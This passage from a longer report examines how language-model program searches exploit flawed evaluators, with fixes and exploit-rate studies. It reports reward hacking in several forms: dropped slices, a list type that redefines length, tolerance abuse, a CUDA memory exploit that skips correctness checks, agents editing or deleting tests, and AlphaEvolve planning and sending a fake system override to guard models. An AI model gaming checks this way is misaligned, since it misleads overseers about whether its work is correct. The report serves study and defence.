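Leaving out a slice is an ordinary programming mistake. Poudel and colleagues call the incident reward hacking in most of their paper and a "bug" in the note to one table. They say the prompt contained the parent program and some other candidates, but not the evaluator's code, so the model had no obvious way of knowing that the evaluator didn't count the tokens.

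The same mistake appeared in three separate runs, but the model need not have intended it. Suppose the model drops the slice by accident in one edit out of 1,000. A run of 500 edits then has a 39% chance of including the mistake at least once, and a run of 1,500 has a 78% chance. A single occurrence can become the search's main result, because the false score puts the program in first place.

Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking depends only on how policies compare in score and true reward, so it covers mistakes as well as deliberate tricks. By this definition, the CacheCraft programs are clear cases of reward hacking, even if nobody cheated.

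Other exploits are harder to explain as accidents. The Prism candidate deleted the memory limit and also caught the resulting error, which looks purposeful. But programmers often catch errors as a routine precaution, so the two changes could have arisen separately. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, an AlphaEvolve user describes a program that defined a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length". Such a list has little use except to satisfy a length requirement.

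An accidental bug is unlikely to get around a new check, but a model that is trying to raise the score may look for a way past it. After the first incident, CacheCraft's evaluator checked that `len(kept_indices)` was equal to the budget, which is enough to catch a dropped slice. But a Python program can define a new type of list and choose what `len` returns for it, so `len` could return 491 for a list that contains every token. To rule this out, the evaluator would have to copy the items into an ordinary list and count those.

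"Cheating" is a more reasonable word when the prompt states a rule and the model writes code that evades it. So it matters whether CacheCraft's prompt mentioned the editable region, even though OpenEvolve would have accepted the same code either way. Poudel and colleagues used a model without step-by-step reasoning in their long run. They expect a stronger reasoning model to respect such a boundary more often, but they did not test this.

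## How do approximate measurements mislead a search?

An evaluator can test for everything its designers want and still pass wrong programs, because it often has to measure approximately. A function can have infinitely many values, and an evaluator can check only some of them. Computers round most fractions, and a timer may stop before a program finishes. As with noisy scores, a search tends to favour the candidates that benefit from such errors.

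### Checking a function at a few points

Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at *x* = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(10π*x*) passes because it is zero at all eleven points, but it is negative everywhere else in the interval and falls to −1 halfway between neighboring points.

A grid with a spacing of 0.01 catches this function because it includes *x* = 0.05. But −sin²(100π*x*) passes the finer grid because it is zero at every grid point, and a similar function exists for any fixed grid. Random points would catch both functions, but if a function is negative on only a thousandth of the interval, eleven random points miss the dip about 99% of the time.

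A limit on how steep the function can be solves the problem. Suppose its slope never exceeds *L* in either direction, and the grid points are a distance *h* apart. Every *x* is then within *h*/2 of some grid point *g*, so

*f*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*g*) − *Lh*/2

If a function's slope never exceeds *L* in absolute value and the grid points are *h* apart, an evaluator can rule out negative values between the points by requiring a value of at least *Lh*/2 at each one. The slope of −sin²(10π*x*) reaches 10π, or about 31.4, so on the original grid, where *h* is 0.1, the function would need a value of at least 1.57 at each point. It fails because its value at every grid point is 0.

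The evaluator has to work out *L* itself rather than take it from the candidate. This is easy for a polynomial. Between 0 and 1, the slope of 2*x*³ − 3*x* + 5 can't exceed 9, which is the sum of each coefficient's size times the exponent in its term (2 × 3 + 3 × 1).

The stricter test also rejects some functions that meet the original condition. For example, *x*² is never negative, but it fails because its value at *x* = 0 is below any positive margin. The developer can get around this by adding a small constant. The slope of *x*² is at most 2 on this interval, so with a spacing of 0.001 the function *x*² + 0.001 passes. The change may lower the candidate's score slightly, but passing the stricter test proves that the new function meets the original condition across the whole interval.

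### Leaky evaluators in mathematics

Georgiev and colleagues call an evaluator with such gaps a "leaky verifier". They attribute a "cheating phenomenon" in their AlphaEvolve experiments to leaky verifiers and to unreliable answers from cheap language models, but they don't say how many of the 67 problems it affected.

The researchers first tried a problem about how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. The evaluator used numerical integration, which estimates an area from a function's values at selected points. A function with narrow spikes at those points can seem to have far more area than it does. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one with an impossibly high score. The researchers say they would now allow only step functions, which are constant on pieces of a fixed width. An evaluator can calculate the overlaps of these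 functions without estimating, and searches with the same restriction set new records on related problems.

Another evaluator was flawed because it joined plotted points with straight lines. The problem asks how few triangles a large network can have, given the share of all possible links it contains. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks at a time. The evaluator plotted each network's share of links against its share of triangles, drew straight lines between neighbouring points, and measured the area underneath. A smaller area earned a better score.

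The true minimum follows a curve that bulges upwards in places. A network with half of all possible links can have no triangles, while one with two thirds of the links must have at least 22.2% of all possible triangles. Midway between these two points, the straight line joining them is at 11.1%, but the true minimum is 11.9%. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and the area under them was smaller than the proven minimum.

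The fix again used a limit on the curve's slope. As links are added, the minimum share of triangles never falls, and it rises at most three times as fast as the share of links. The new evaluator therefore drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line with a slope of 3 to the right. The true curve can't be above any of these lines, so the area beneath all of them is never smaller than the area beneath the true curve. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

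In his blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025), Terence Tao, one of the project's four researchers, describes a search misled by a tolerance, the amount of error an evaluator allows. AlphaEvolve had to find a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The first evaluator treated distances as equal if they matched to high precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, which made their distances indistinguishable. The final evaluator divided the error by the square of the polygon's shortest side, so bunching the corners together made the score much worse. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every corner has three others at the same distance from it, but none with four.

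The "moving sofa" problem is to find the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. AlphaEvolve proposed a path as a list of positions, and the evaluator calculated the largest sofa that could follow it. An evaluator that checked only the listed positions would let a sofa pass through the wall between two of them. The researchers therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout the movement. In a three-dimensional version with two turns, they proved that AlphaEvolve's sofa has a volume of at least 1.81 and estimated the true volume at 1.84. The proven volume is less than 2% below the estimate and still exceeds the estimated volumes of the two previously known designs, 1.74 and 1.77.

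A search may also settle on a trivial solution, which is valid but of no interest. One experiment used AlphaEvolve to look for a counterexample to Sidorenko's conjecture, an inequality about networks. A uniform network makes the two sides of the inequality equal, so a search can come very close to a counterexample without making progress toward one. The researchers added a penalty for nearly uniform networks, but AlphaEvolve still found no counterexample.

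Despite these faults, AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solutions to 23 of the 67 problems, matched them on 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). But some of the faults were unusually easy to notice. In the triangle problem, for example, the researchers knew the correct answer, so they could see that the score was too good. On an open problem, researchers don't have a known answer to compare against and can mistake a slightly inflated score for a discovery.

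### The cost of exact checks

Tao recommends calculating with exact numbers or with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain it. If a measurement is uncertain, the evaluator should use the worst value in the range. Exact and interval arithmetic are both slower than ordinary computer arithmetic, so evaluators that use them can score fewer candidates.

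On a problem about functions and their frequencies, Georgiev and colleagues tried both a fast evaluator with loopholes and a slower one that used exact fractions. On another problem, they checked polynomials at a limited number of points during the search and at more points afterwards. Using fewer points during the search saves time, but even the finer check can miss values between points unless the evaluator uses a limit on the polynomial's slope.

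Restricting the candidates can sometimes make exact checks require little computation. One problem asks how often a set of points can lie on a set of lines. Rounding can move a point off a line, so the researchers allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with fractional slopes and intercepts. The evaluator could then check every point exactly, but the search could no longer find arrangements that are impossible on a whole-number grid.

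A very small error can also be the starting point for a proof. In the kissing problem, when the total overlap between spheres was below about 10⁻²⁰, the researchers could prove that an arrangement with no overlap exists. For "spherical designs", sets of points on a sphere that give the correct average for every polynomial up to a chosen degree, they accepted errors below 10⁻⁸. Some of these sets improved on published records, but the researchers described them only as high-precision candidates and left the proof that exact designs lie nearby for later work.

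### Language models inside the evaluator

In two side experiments, the evolved programs had to question cheap language models. One task was to identify a hidden mathematical function by measuring its values and asking simple questions of a model that had access to it. Despite instructions never to reveal the function, the model sometimes repeated the formula while explaining its answer, and the best programs became good at triggering this mistake. The researchers then accepted only "yes" or "no" and treated any other reply as "yes", but the model still often gave wrong answers.

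The other task was a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors, which hid $0, $100 and $110. One guard always told the truth, another always lied, and the third told the truth only about the prize behind Door A. Language models played the guards, and a program could ask two yes-or-no questions before it opened a door. Its score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes.

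Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that would win $110 every time if the guards followed their rules. It averaged only $83 because the models playing the guards often misunderstood questions about what they would say if asked something else. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then generated notes that included the line "we attack the framework of the simulation itself" and a plan for a prompt injection, which is text designed to override a model's instructions. The final program averaged the full $110 by sending the guards a false system override that told them to tell the truth.

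The evaluator therefore scored a correct solution about a quarter lower than one that broke the puzzle's rules. This exploit is also harder to call an accident than the missing slice in CacheCraft, because the plan appears in the notes before the program carries it out.

### Rounding and tolerances

Most programs store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. Suppose two circles have radii of 0.1 and 0.2, and their centres are 0.3 apart. They touch without overlapping, but a strict check would reject them because 0.3 is less than the calculated sum of the radii.

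Rounding can make an evaluator reject valid circle packings, so developers add a tolerance. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the evaluator accepts two circles if the distance between their centres is no more than a millionth below the sum of their radii. This also allows circles to overlap by up to a millionth. If 26 circles touch one another and the walls of a square, and the tolerance applies to both kinds of contact, each radius can grow by half a millionth, which adds 0.000013 to the sum of the radii.

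A search for the largest total can score higher by using this allowance. *SpecEvo* (2026), a system that gives written advice to its programs during a search, includes the allowance in its rules, which makes the error margin part of the task. For a problem with 21 circles, it advises programs to keep the centres at least as far apart as the sum of the radii "minus the tolerance, as the validator requires".

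Approximate measurements can also mislead ordinary optimisation software that involves no language model. *Automating Idealness Proofs for Binary Programs with Application to Rectangle Packing* (2026) reports that Gurobi, a widely used commercial optimiser, can produce solutions that rely on its tolerances and that exact arithmetic would not allow. Exact versions of such software exist for some kinds of problem, but not for the kind the study needed.

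### The record for 26 circles

Tolerances matter most when competing results are very close. In the problem of packing 26 circles into a square of side 1, the best systems' results now differ by less than 10⁻⁶. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), AlphaEvolve's evaluator allows no overlap, while OpenEvolve's has a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

ShinkaEvolve used OpenEvolve's evaluator for its main run. Lange and colleagues then tested the winning packing with AlphaEvolve's stricter code, and it passed after they reduced every radius by 10⁻⁸. This reduction leaves a gap of 2 × 10⁻⁸ between circles that would otherwise touch, which is far larger than any rounding error. They repeated the search with the strict check from the start, which took more samples and gave a slightly lower total.

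Later work checks its results more carefully. The program evolved by *EvoDuet* (2026) shrinks its circles until none touch. *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square* (Agarwal, 2026) uses a check that involves no rounding. Each centre and radius is a decimal with 50 digits after the point, which the checking program treats as an exact fraction. The program then tests 429 conditions using only whole-number arithmetic. Four conditions per circle test whether it lies inside the square, and one condition for each of the 325 pairs tests whether the two circles overlap. The program compares squared distances to avoid calculating square roots.

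| Packing | Sum of radii | Check |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, as published | 2.635862760 | no tolerance |
| ShinkaEvolve, main run | 2.635983099 | tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
| The same packing with smaller radii | 2.635982839 | no tolerance |
| ShinkaEvolve, strict run | 2.635977709 | no tolerance |
| *EvoDuet* | 2.635983085 | circles shrunk until none touch |
| Agarwal | 2.635983085 | exact whole-number arithmetic |

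ShinkaEvolve's main run appears to have the highest total only because of the tolerance. After the correction, its packing falls just below Agarwal's. *ThetaEvolve* credits ShinkaEvolve with an even higher total, 2.635983283, and a smaller tolerance. Neither figure matches the account by Lange and colleagues. Differences in the seventh decimal place therefore mean little without the coordinates and the rules of the check.

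ShinkaEvolve's lead over AlphaEvolve is about 0.00012, and the correction hardly changes it. But AlphaEvolve's published packing was not its best. Georgiev and colleagues explain that they simplified it and cut off its later digits because the previous record was listed to only three decimal places. After other researchers refined the packing, a brief new run of AlphaEvolve beat their results. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which system searches better.

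As with the 512-point cap set, a better packing may still exist. Agarwal proves that no packing of 26 circles has a total above 2.71692, about 3% more than the best known total.

Records for other packings are now cheap to produce, which makes a reliable check more important. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records on Packomania, a website that lists the best known packings, for a total of $28. Its checker has no tolerance and shares no code with the program that finds the packings. It also shrinks the circles slightly, because even a strict check can make rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic.

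### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that translated code from PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, into CUDA kernels and used evolutionary search to make them faster. CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its graphics processors (GPUs), and a kernel is a program that runs on a GPU. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the PyTorch versions. With its technical report, Sakana AI released an archive of kernels that it called "verified".

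*Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a news article, reports that one user who tested the kernels found a threefold slowdown instead of a speedup. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, traced the problem to a subtle mistake in the code. He added that the wildly different results from Sakana's two benchmark runs should have been a warning.

Sakana AI (2025) acknowledged on 22 February, in an update on its *AI CUDA Engineer*, that the system had found a way to "cheat". It had discovered "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company credited readers, including @main_horse, with finding the problem.

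One known exploit of this kind depends on the order of the evaluator's steps. The evaluator runs the original program to obtain the correct answer, then releases the memory that holds it. When the candidate kernel allocates memory for its own output, it receives the same block, with the correct answer still in it. A kernel that computes nothing then appears correct and extremely fast.

Sakana later built a new benchmark, robust-kbench, partly to close such loopholes. It rejects tasks whose correct outputs all lie between −0.01 and 0.01, or hardly vary. If an evaluator accepts errors of up to 0.01 and the correct outputs are 0.004, −0.007 and 0.002, a kernel that always returns zero would pass. If the correct outputs are all within 0.01 of 5, a kernel that always returns 5 would pass.

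The new benchmark also tests kernels with several input configurations and several sets of starting values. According to its documentation, kernels could exploit earlier benchmarks by relying on particular input shapes. For example, a kernel that works only for square matrices passes if the evaluator tests only square ones.

Sakana's original web page for the project now presents this later work, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. The paper's abstract says that the new kernels outperform PyTorch in practical applications but gives no figure to replace the original claim of a 10 to 100 times speedup.

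### Timing code on a GPU

GPU timing can be wrong in the same direction every time, in addition to the random errors that affect any timing. The main processor hands a kernel to the GPU and carries on without waiting for it to finish. Suppose the handover takes 0.01 milliseconds and the kernel then runs for 5 milliseconds. If the evaluator stops its clock after the handover, the kernel appears 500 times as fast as it is.

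The evaluator therefore has to wait for the GPU to finish before it stops the clock. But a GPU can process several queues, called streams. If a kernel moves its work to a second stream and the evaluator waits only for the first, the measured time is still too short. Repeating the measurement doesn't help, because every run leaves out the same work.

A check for hidden streams may miss other faults. The start-up Wafer found this with a kernel for AMD's GPUs that requested more shared memory (a small, fast memory on the chip) than the hardware allows. The kernel passed all of Wafer's existing checks under version 6.4 of AMD's ROCm software, and the staff investigated only because its measured performance looked wrong. It crashed immediately under ROCm 7, which rejects such requests.

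Wafer's evaluator already ran each kernel several times to look for hidden streams, but it compared only the timings and discarded the outputs. The company added a check that compares the outputs as well. This check can expose a memory fault that changes the result between runs, but a kernel that returns the same wrong answer every time will still pass.

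## What does a scorer miss when no program exploits it?

Programs can also work poorly for users without exploiting the evaluator. CacheCraft's false programs were detectable because they scored almost as well as a model with its full memory. A program that exploits nothing but was tested too narrowly gets a believable score, so nothing looks wrong until someone uses it in new conditions.

### Compression rules that worked at one setting

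CacheCraft produced a failure of this kind too. Poudel and colleagues evolved the first four versions of their compression rule at only 12% compression, meaning that the rule discarded 12% of the tokens in a prompt. The score on RULER rose from 76.9 for the first version to 85.5 for the fourth. When they tested the fourth version at other settings, it scored about 20 points below existing rules at 25% compression and about 40 points below them at 83%.

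A rule that recognises useless tokens but ranks the useful ones badly can do well at mild compression and fail at heavy compression. To discard 12% of a 4,096-token prompt, it has to find about 490 tokens that the model can do without, but to discard 83%, it has to find the 700 or so that matter most.

Good and bad rules also get similar scores when compression is mild. Six rules in the paper's main comparison scored between 93.7 and 95.6 at 25% compression, but between 42.2 and 84.6 at 88%. The fourth version's score of 85.5 was already a warning, since all six rules did better at 25%, a harder setting than the one it was tested in.

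The researchers then moved the search to 83% compression and gave it a new starting program based on published measures of attention. That program scored about 91.2 before evolution began, and evolution added about 0.2 points. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the researchers' new set-up.

The final rule, FRC, did worse on LongBench-v2 than ExpectedAttention, the best of the published rules. LongBench-v2 asks multiple-choice questions that require understanding a long document, while RULER mostly tests whether a model can find particular facts in a long prompt. At 83% compression, Llama 3.1 8B answered 18.7% of the LongBench-v2 questions correctly with FRC and 26.4% with ExpectedAttention. This comparison is shaky because guessing among the four options would score 25%, and the model scored only about 29% with its full memory. A score well below 25% suggests that the model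 often failed to give a usable answer.

An exploratory test with questions about whole books supports the same conclusion. The uncompressed model scored 40%. With half the tokens removed, it scored 38% under ExpectedAttention and 4% under FRC. Poudel and colleagues' explanation is that FRC favours tokens that matter to the end of the prompt, and so discards early passages that a reader would need. More than half of FRC's formula depends on how strongly the last 32 tokens attend to each earlier one.

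Using LongBench-v2 as the score did not fix the rule. In another 500 iterations starting from FRC, no candidate beat FRC. The researchers suspect that the search needs different measures to build on.

### Scheduling jobs in the cloud

Cloud companies sell spare machines, called spot instances, at discounts of 60% to 90%, but can take them back at any time. In one of the Berkeley problems, a program has to finish a job by a deadline as cheaply as possible. At each moment it can use a spot instance, pay full price for a reliable machine, or wait. The evaluator replays records of when spot instances were available.

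The best evolved rule came from GEPA, one of three open systems in the study. It met every deadline and saved about 6% more on average than the best published rule. The rules from the other two systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, cost more than the published rule, averaged over three runs.

A search run on only one pattern of availability may produce a rule that suits only that pattern. If spot instances in the records always come back within an hour, a rule that waits for one is safe, but the same rule could be expensive in a region where they disappear for a day. Cheng and colleagues write that evolving on a single pattern produced rules that performed worse on unseen workloads, but the appendix they cite describes a different experiment, which compared a search on 3% of the training records with a search on all of them. The warning is reasonable, but this experiment doesn't support it.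 The two searches gave similar results, which if anything suggests that a small sample can be enough.

They also varied how much information the language model received about each candidate's results. The search reduced costs by 7.7% when the model got only the overall cost, by 13.0% when it also got the five scenarios in which the candidate did worst, and by 10.2% when it got a detailed breakdown for every record.

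Cheng and colleagues suggest that the detailed feedback led to overfitting, which means fitting a program to peculiarities of its test data. A model that sees where each record went wrong can add a special case for it. The three figures alone can't confirm this, because a long report might also distract the model from the main problem. If a rule were overfitted, it would do better on the records used in the search than on new ones.

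### When fitting the tests is the goal

Overfitting is harmful only if the program will be run on new inputs. Hash Code, a former Google programming contest, gave teams a set of input files and scored the solutions they submitted for those files. The files were public from the start, and nobody would run the teams' programs on anything else.

*Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming* (Veličković, Vitvitskyi et al., 2024) used FunSearch on the contest's eight online qualifying rounds, with a separate search for each input file. The results would have placed in the top 1% of teams in all eight rounds and beaten the winning team in five, but the searches ran after the contests and without the original time limit.

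A function could legitimately exploit a quirk of one file. The submitted solution is enough to verify its own score, as a finished packing is, so the function's poor performance on other files doesn't weaken the result.

### Bin-packing rules on other items

Bin-packing rules have to work on new items. FunSearch evolved its rules on two kinds of item sequence. In one, sizes were spread evenly between 20 and 100, and bins held 150. In the other, sizes followed a Weibull distribution, clustered around a middle value, and bins held 100. On new sequences of the same kind, the evolved rules beat best fit, which puts each item in the fullest bin with enough room.

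Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested the rules on 6,064 sequences from 12 collections, alongside other evolved rules and five written by people. The table compares best fit with FunSearch's Weibull rule. Each figure is the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum, which is the total item size divided by the bin size.

| Sequences | Best fit | FunSearch's Weibull rule |
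|---|---|---|
| Weibull, 1,000 items | 4.63 | 3.66 |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.14 | 0.69 |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.00 | 0.37 |
| The 12 collections, on average | 5.85 | 113.21 |

The Weibull rule wasted far less space than best fit on the kind of sequence it was developed for. On other sequences, it used more than twice the minimum number of bins, and it matched or beat the other rules on only one. FunSearch's main rule for evenly spread sizes did much better, coming second overall to best fit and performing nearly as well on most collections.

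Narrow tests can also lead to the wrong choice of program. The paper on a later system, Evolution of Heuristics, compared two of the system's own rules on 30 sequences, all with sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution. The rule rated weaker in that comparison did better in broader tests by Sim and colleagues.

*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) explains why the rules succeed and fail. The rule for evenly spread sizes puts an item in a bin only if that leaves at most 7 units of space or more than 21. Every item in its training data had a size of at least 20, so a gap smaller than 20 could never be filled. The rule therefore allows tiny gaps, which waste little space, and avoids medium ones.

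The same caution wastes space when items are small. Suppose 300 items of size 5 arrive and each bin holds 150. Best fit puts 30 items in each bin and uses 10 bins. The evolved rule stops filling a bin when 25 units are left, because one more item would leave a gap of 20. It puts only 25 items in each bin and uses 12 bins.

The evolved rule also does worse than best fit on sequences of fewer than about 90 items, even when item sizes are between 20 and 100. It keeps space open for later items, and a short sequence ends before they arrive. FunSearch's training sequences for this rule had 120 items.

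The search was set up to find specialised rules, and Herrmann and Pallez call the lack of robustness unsurprising. They accept that their own alternative shares it. Their alternative uses the same principle but makes the two limits adjustable. With limits chosen for each kind of item, it beat FunSearch's rules by 0.7% and 0.1% on the kinds of item FunSearch trained on, and it also worked on other distributions that have few small items and long sequences. Finding good limits took a few minutes on a laptop. The original result still holds for the items FunSearch trained on, but it gives little reason to use the rules on other kinds.

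Herrmann and Pallez also object to calling the rules a mathematical discovery. They found no earlier work on bin packing with these distributions, so beating best fit on them did not solve an established problem.

### Patches that pass but that maintainers would reject

More test inputs can't help with a quality the evaluator never measures. For example, open-source maintainers have to read, extend and repair a project's code for years, so they may reject a change that works but is badly written.

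For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches that language models had written for SWE-bench Verified. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and merging it means accepting it. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Nobody told the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch.

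Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every model's merge rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted counts as 50%. The adjusted merge rate was still 24.2 percentage points below the share of patches that passed the tests, compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches.

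Maintainers' fussiness alone doesn't explain the gap. METR also had each patch rated on how far it had progressed towards one the maintainer would accept. When every patch rated above 80% counted as a success, the models' scores were again roughly half their test scores, while about 85% of the human patches passed.

The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not solve the problem or broke other code, which means that the tests had accepted wrong answers. They rejected others that worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its patches failed on code quality alone, and the share of acceptable patches hardly changed. Its test score was therefore much higher, but the maintainers would barely have noticed the improvement. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Claude models.

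Each model had only one attempt, without the chance human contributors normally have to respond to a reviewer. METR expects that better instructions and feedback would remove many of the faults. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the old human patches. The newest model in the study is more than a year old, so the size of the gap may have changed. METR found weak signs that the gap was growing, but these disappeared when it looked only at models that were the best available when released.

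METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, looked at much larger changes. The human versions averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. METR staff took one attempt by an AI agent at each of 18 tasks and judged by hand whether a project could merge it without substantial extra work. They looked for missing functions, missing tests, poor documentation and bad formatting. *METR Research Update*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, reports that the agents often wrote code that worked but that nobody could easily use as it stood.

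### Security

Ordinary tests are also a poor guide to security. They check that a program correctly handles the inputs its users are expected to send, but an attacker looks for inputs nobody expected. Suppose a login page builds a database query by pasting in whatever the visitor types as a name. The page works for ordinary names, so it passes tests that use them. But an attacker can type a fragment of database code instead, and the database may run it.

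To score security, an evaluator has to attack the program, and it can try only the attacks its developers thought of. Searching for faster programs makes this problem worse, because it favours programs that drop any check the tests don't require.

One of the Berkeley problems was to evolve C++ code that decides how fast computers in a data centre send data to one another. The evaluator rewarded high throughput and short queues. With ShinkaEvolve, GPT-5 wrote long programs, some of which used memory after freeing it or followed invalid pointers, faults that often cause security holes. Gemini 3 Pro's shorter programs did not have these faults. Cheng and colleagues recommend limiting program length, though they also found that longer programs did better on problems that combine several techniques.

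### Simulators

Many evaluators never run a candidate in the system it is meant for. Cheng and colleagues used simulators for most of their ten problems. A simulator can be orders of magnitude faster than the real system, and its code is short enough to fit in a language model's prompt. The simulator for distributing experts among GPUs, for example, has 168 lines.

A short simulator has to leave things out. The one for database transactions, for example, counts every operation as one unit of time. Suppose schedule A finishes after 10 operations in a row and schedule B after 8, so the simulator scores B higher. In a real database, an operation that has to fetch data from a disk might take five times as long as the others. If B includes three of those and A only one, B takes 20 units and A takes 14. The simulator has ranked the slower schedule first, although neither schedule exploits anything.

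Whether a simulator's simplification matters depends on the candidates it scores. If all the schedules contain about the same number of disk operations, treating those operations the same as any others changes none of the rankings. Cheng and colleagues write that the accuracy a simulator needs depends on the solutions the search explores as well as on the system. Researchers usually check a simulator with designs people have already built, but an evolutionary search may produce designs that depend on something those checks never tested.

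They propose evaluating in stages, from a crude cost model through increasingly detailed simulators to the real system. However, a good design that the crude model wrongly rejects never reaches the later stages. They also suggest adjusting a simulator until its measurements match those of the real system. Their own study does not measure how far the simulator differs from the real system, so its largest improvements, such as a 60% shorter transaction schedule, are results for the simulator.

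### When an incomplete evaluator is good enough

An evaluator does not have to cover every requirement if a person reviews the winning program before anyone uses it. The reviewer has to read only that program, not the thousands of candidates the evaluator may have to judge. An experienced programmer may need only a few minutes to check a requirement that would be hard to write as a test, such as "fits the style of our other code".

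Cheng and colleagues argue that this division of labour suits their field because the evolved code is often a small, central part of a system. They report that they readily understood the programs in all ten problems. For example, the program for distributing experts sorts them by workload and assigns them to the GPUs in a zigzag. With four GPUs and eight experts whose workloads run from 8 down to 1, the first pass assigns 8, 7, 6 and 5. The second pass goes backwards, so the GPU with 5 receives 4 and the GPU with 8 receives 1, and every GPU has a total of 9. A reader can see that the program leaves out no expert, and that one expert with a very large workload would upset the balance unless the program had first copied it to several GPUs.

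Across the ten problems, the evolved programs averaged 262 lines with OpenEvolve and 458 with ShinkaEvolve, which is a lot to review carefully. A reviewer who finds a serious fault can reject the program but can't recover what the search would have found with a better evaluator. If reviewers reject half of the programs that pass the evaluator, as in METR's study, much of the search is wasted.

Short code can be hard to understand too. Romera-Paredes and colleagues present readable programs as an advantage of FunSearch, and its rule for evenly spread item sizes is little more than a list of conditions. A reviewer who sees that it avoids gaps of up to 21 units can ask what happens when the items are small. The Weibull rule is only a few lines long, but one line subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score. Herrmann and Pallez, both scheduling experts, could not work out the rule's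 behaviour from the code. They had to run it on 50,000 items and compare its choices with those of a simpler rule to find that it avoids leaving gaps smaller than about 20 units unless the item fits exactly, a limit that appears nowhere in the code.

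## How often do models exploit evaluators, and do stronger models do it more?

Cases such as CacheCraft show that language models exploit evaluators, but not how often. Published rates run from 0% to more than 90%, largely because researchers measure different things. Some count how many evaluators have a specification gap that a model could exploit, as in a recent audit of 1,968 tasks for command-line agents. Others count how often a model exploits such a gap, either when the instructions don't mention exploits or when they forbid them.

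Suppose 20% of a company's evaluators have a usable gap, and a model exploits 30% of those, which is 6% of all the evaluators. A study that used only evaluators with gaps would be correct to report 30%, or perhaps 5% if its prompt strictly prohibited exploiting them.

Researchers also define exploits in different ways. NIST, the US government's standards institute, counts any solution the evaluator did not intend as cheating, even if it broke no stated rule and the model had no way of knowing that it was unintended. This definition suits anyone who wants to know whether a score is valid. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines cheating more narrowly, counting only actions that go outside the permitted scope or that the rules explicitly prohibit.

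### When an honest solution is possible

In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 exploited the evaluator in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a small set of research-engineering tasks, but in only 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a larger and more varied set. The model can read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, but on only some HCAST tasks. The rate also varied a lot within RE-Bench. One task is to speed up a script that trains a language model while leaving the resulting model almost unchanged, and o3 exploited its evaluator in nearly every run.

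*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found much lower rates on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest exercises. Each coding agent got a folder with the problem, most of its tests and the script that runs them, and could change any of these files. The researchers held back up to ten tests per problem. Nine of the problems had unfair tests, such as tests that accepted only one of several correct answers.

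| Behaviour | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear exploit, 145 problems with fair tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Partial solution with guesswork, same problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted the tests after passing, same problems | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Clear exploit, nine problems with unfair tests | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

An exploit counts as clear if the agent stored answers to particular tests or changed the testing files to make the tests easier to pass. On the fair problems, the percentages correspond to one, three and one exploits. Two of Claude's three exploits failed the visible tests, so a program search would have discarded them.

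Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but unfair tests plausibly lead to more exploits, since an honest solution often can't pass them. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and its successor found that such tests are common.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer jobs, such as extracting records from a server log or training a small model, that offered both a shortcut and an honest solution. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. By the paper's description, each model did 180 tasks, counting each task in a chain separately, so 13.9% would be 25 exploits. A model with no exploits in 180 independent tasks could still have a true rate of more than 1%, and a program search may generate thousands of candidates, so even such a model could produce many exploits.

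### When no honest solution exists

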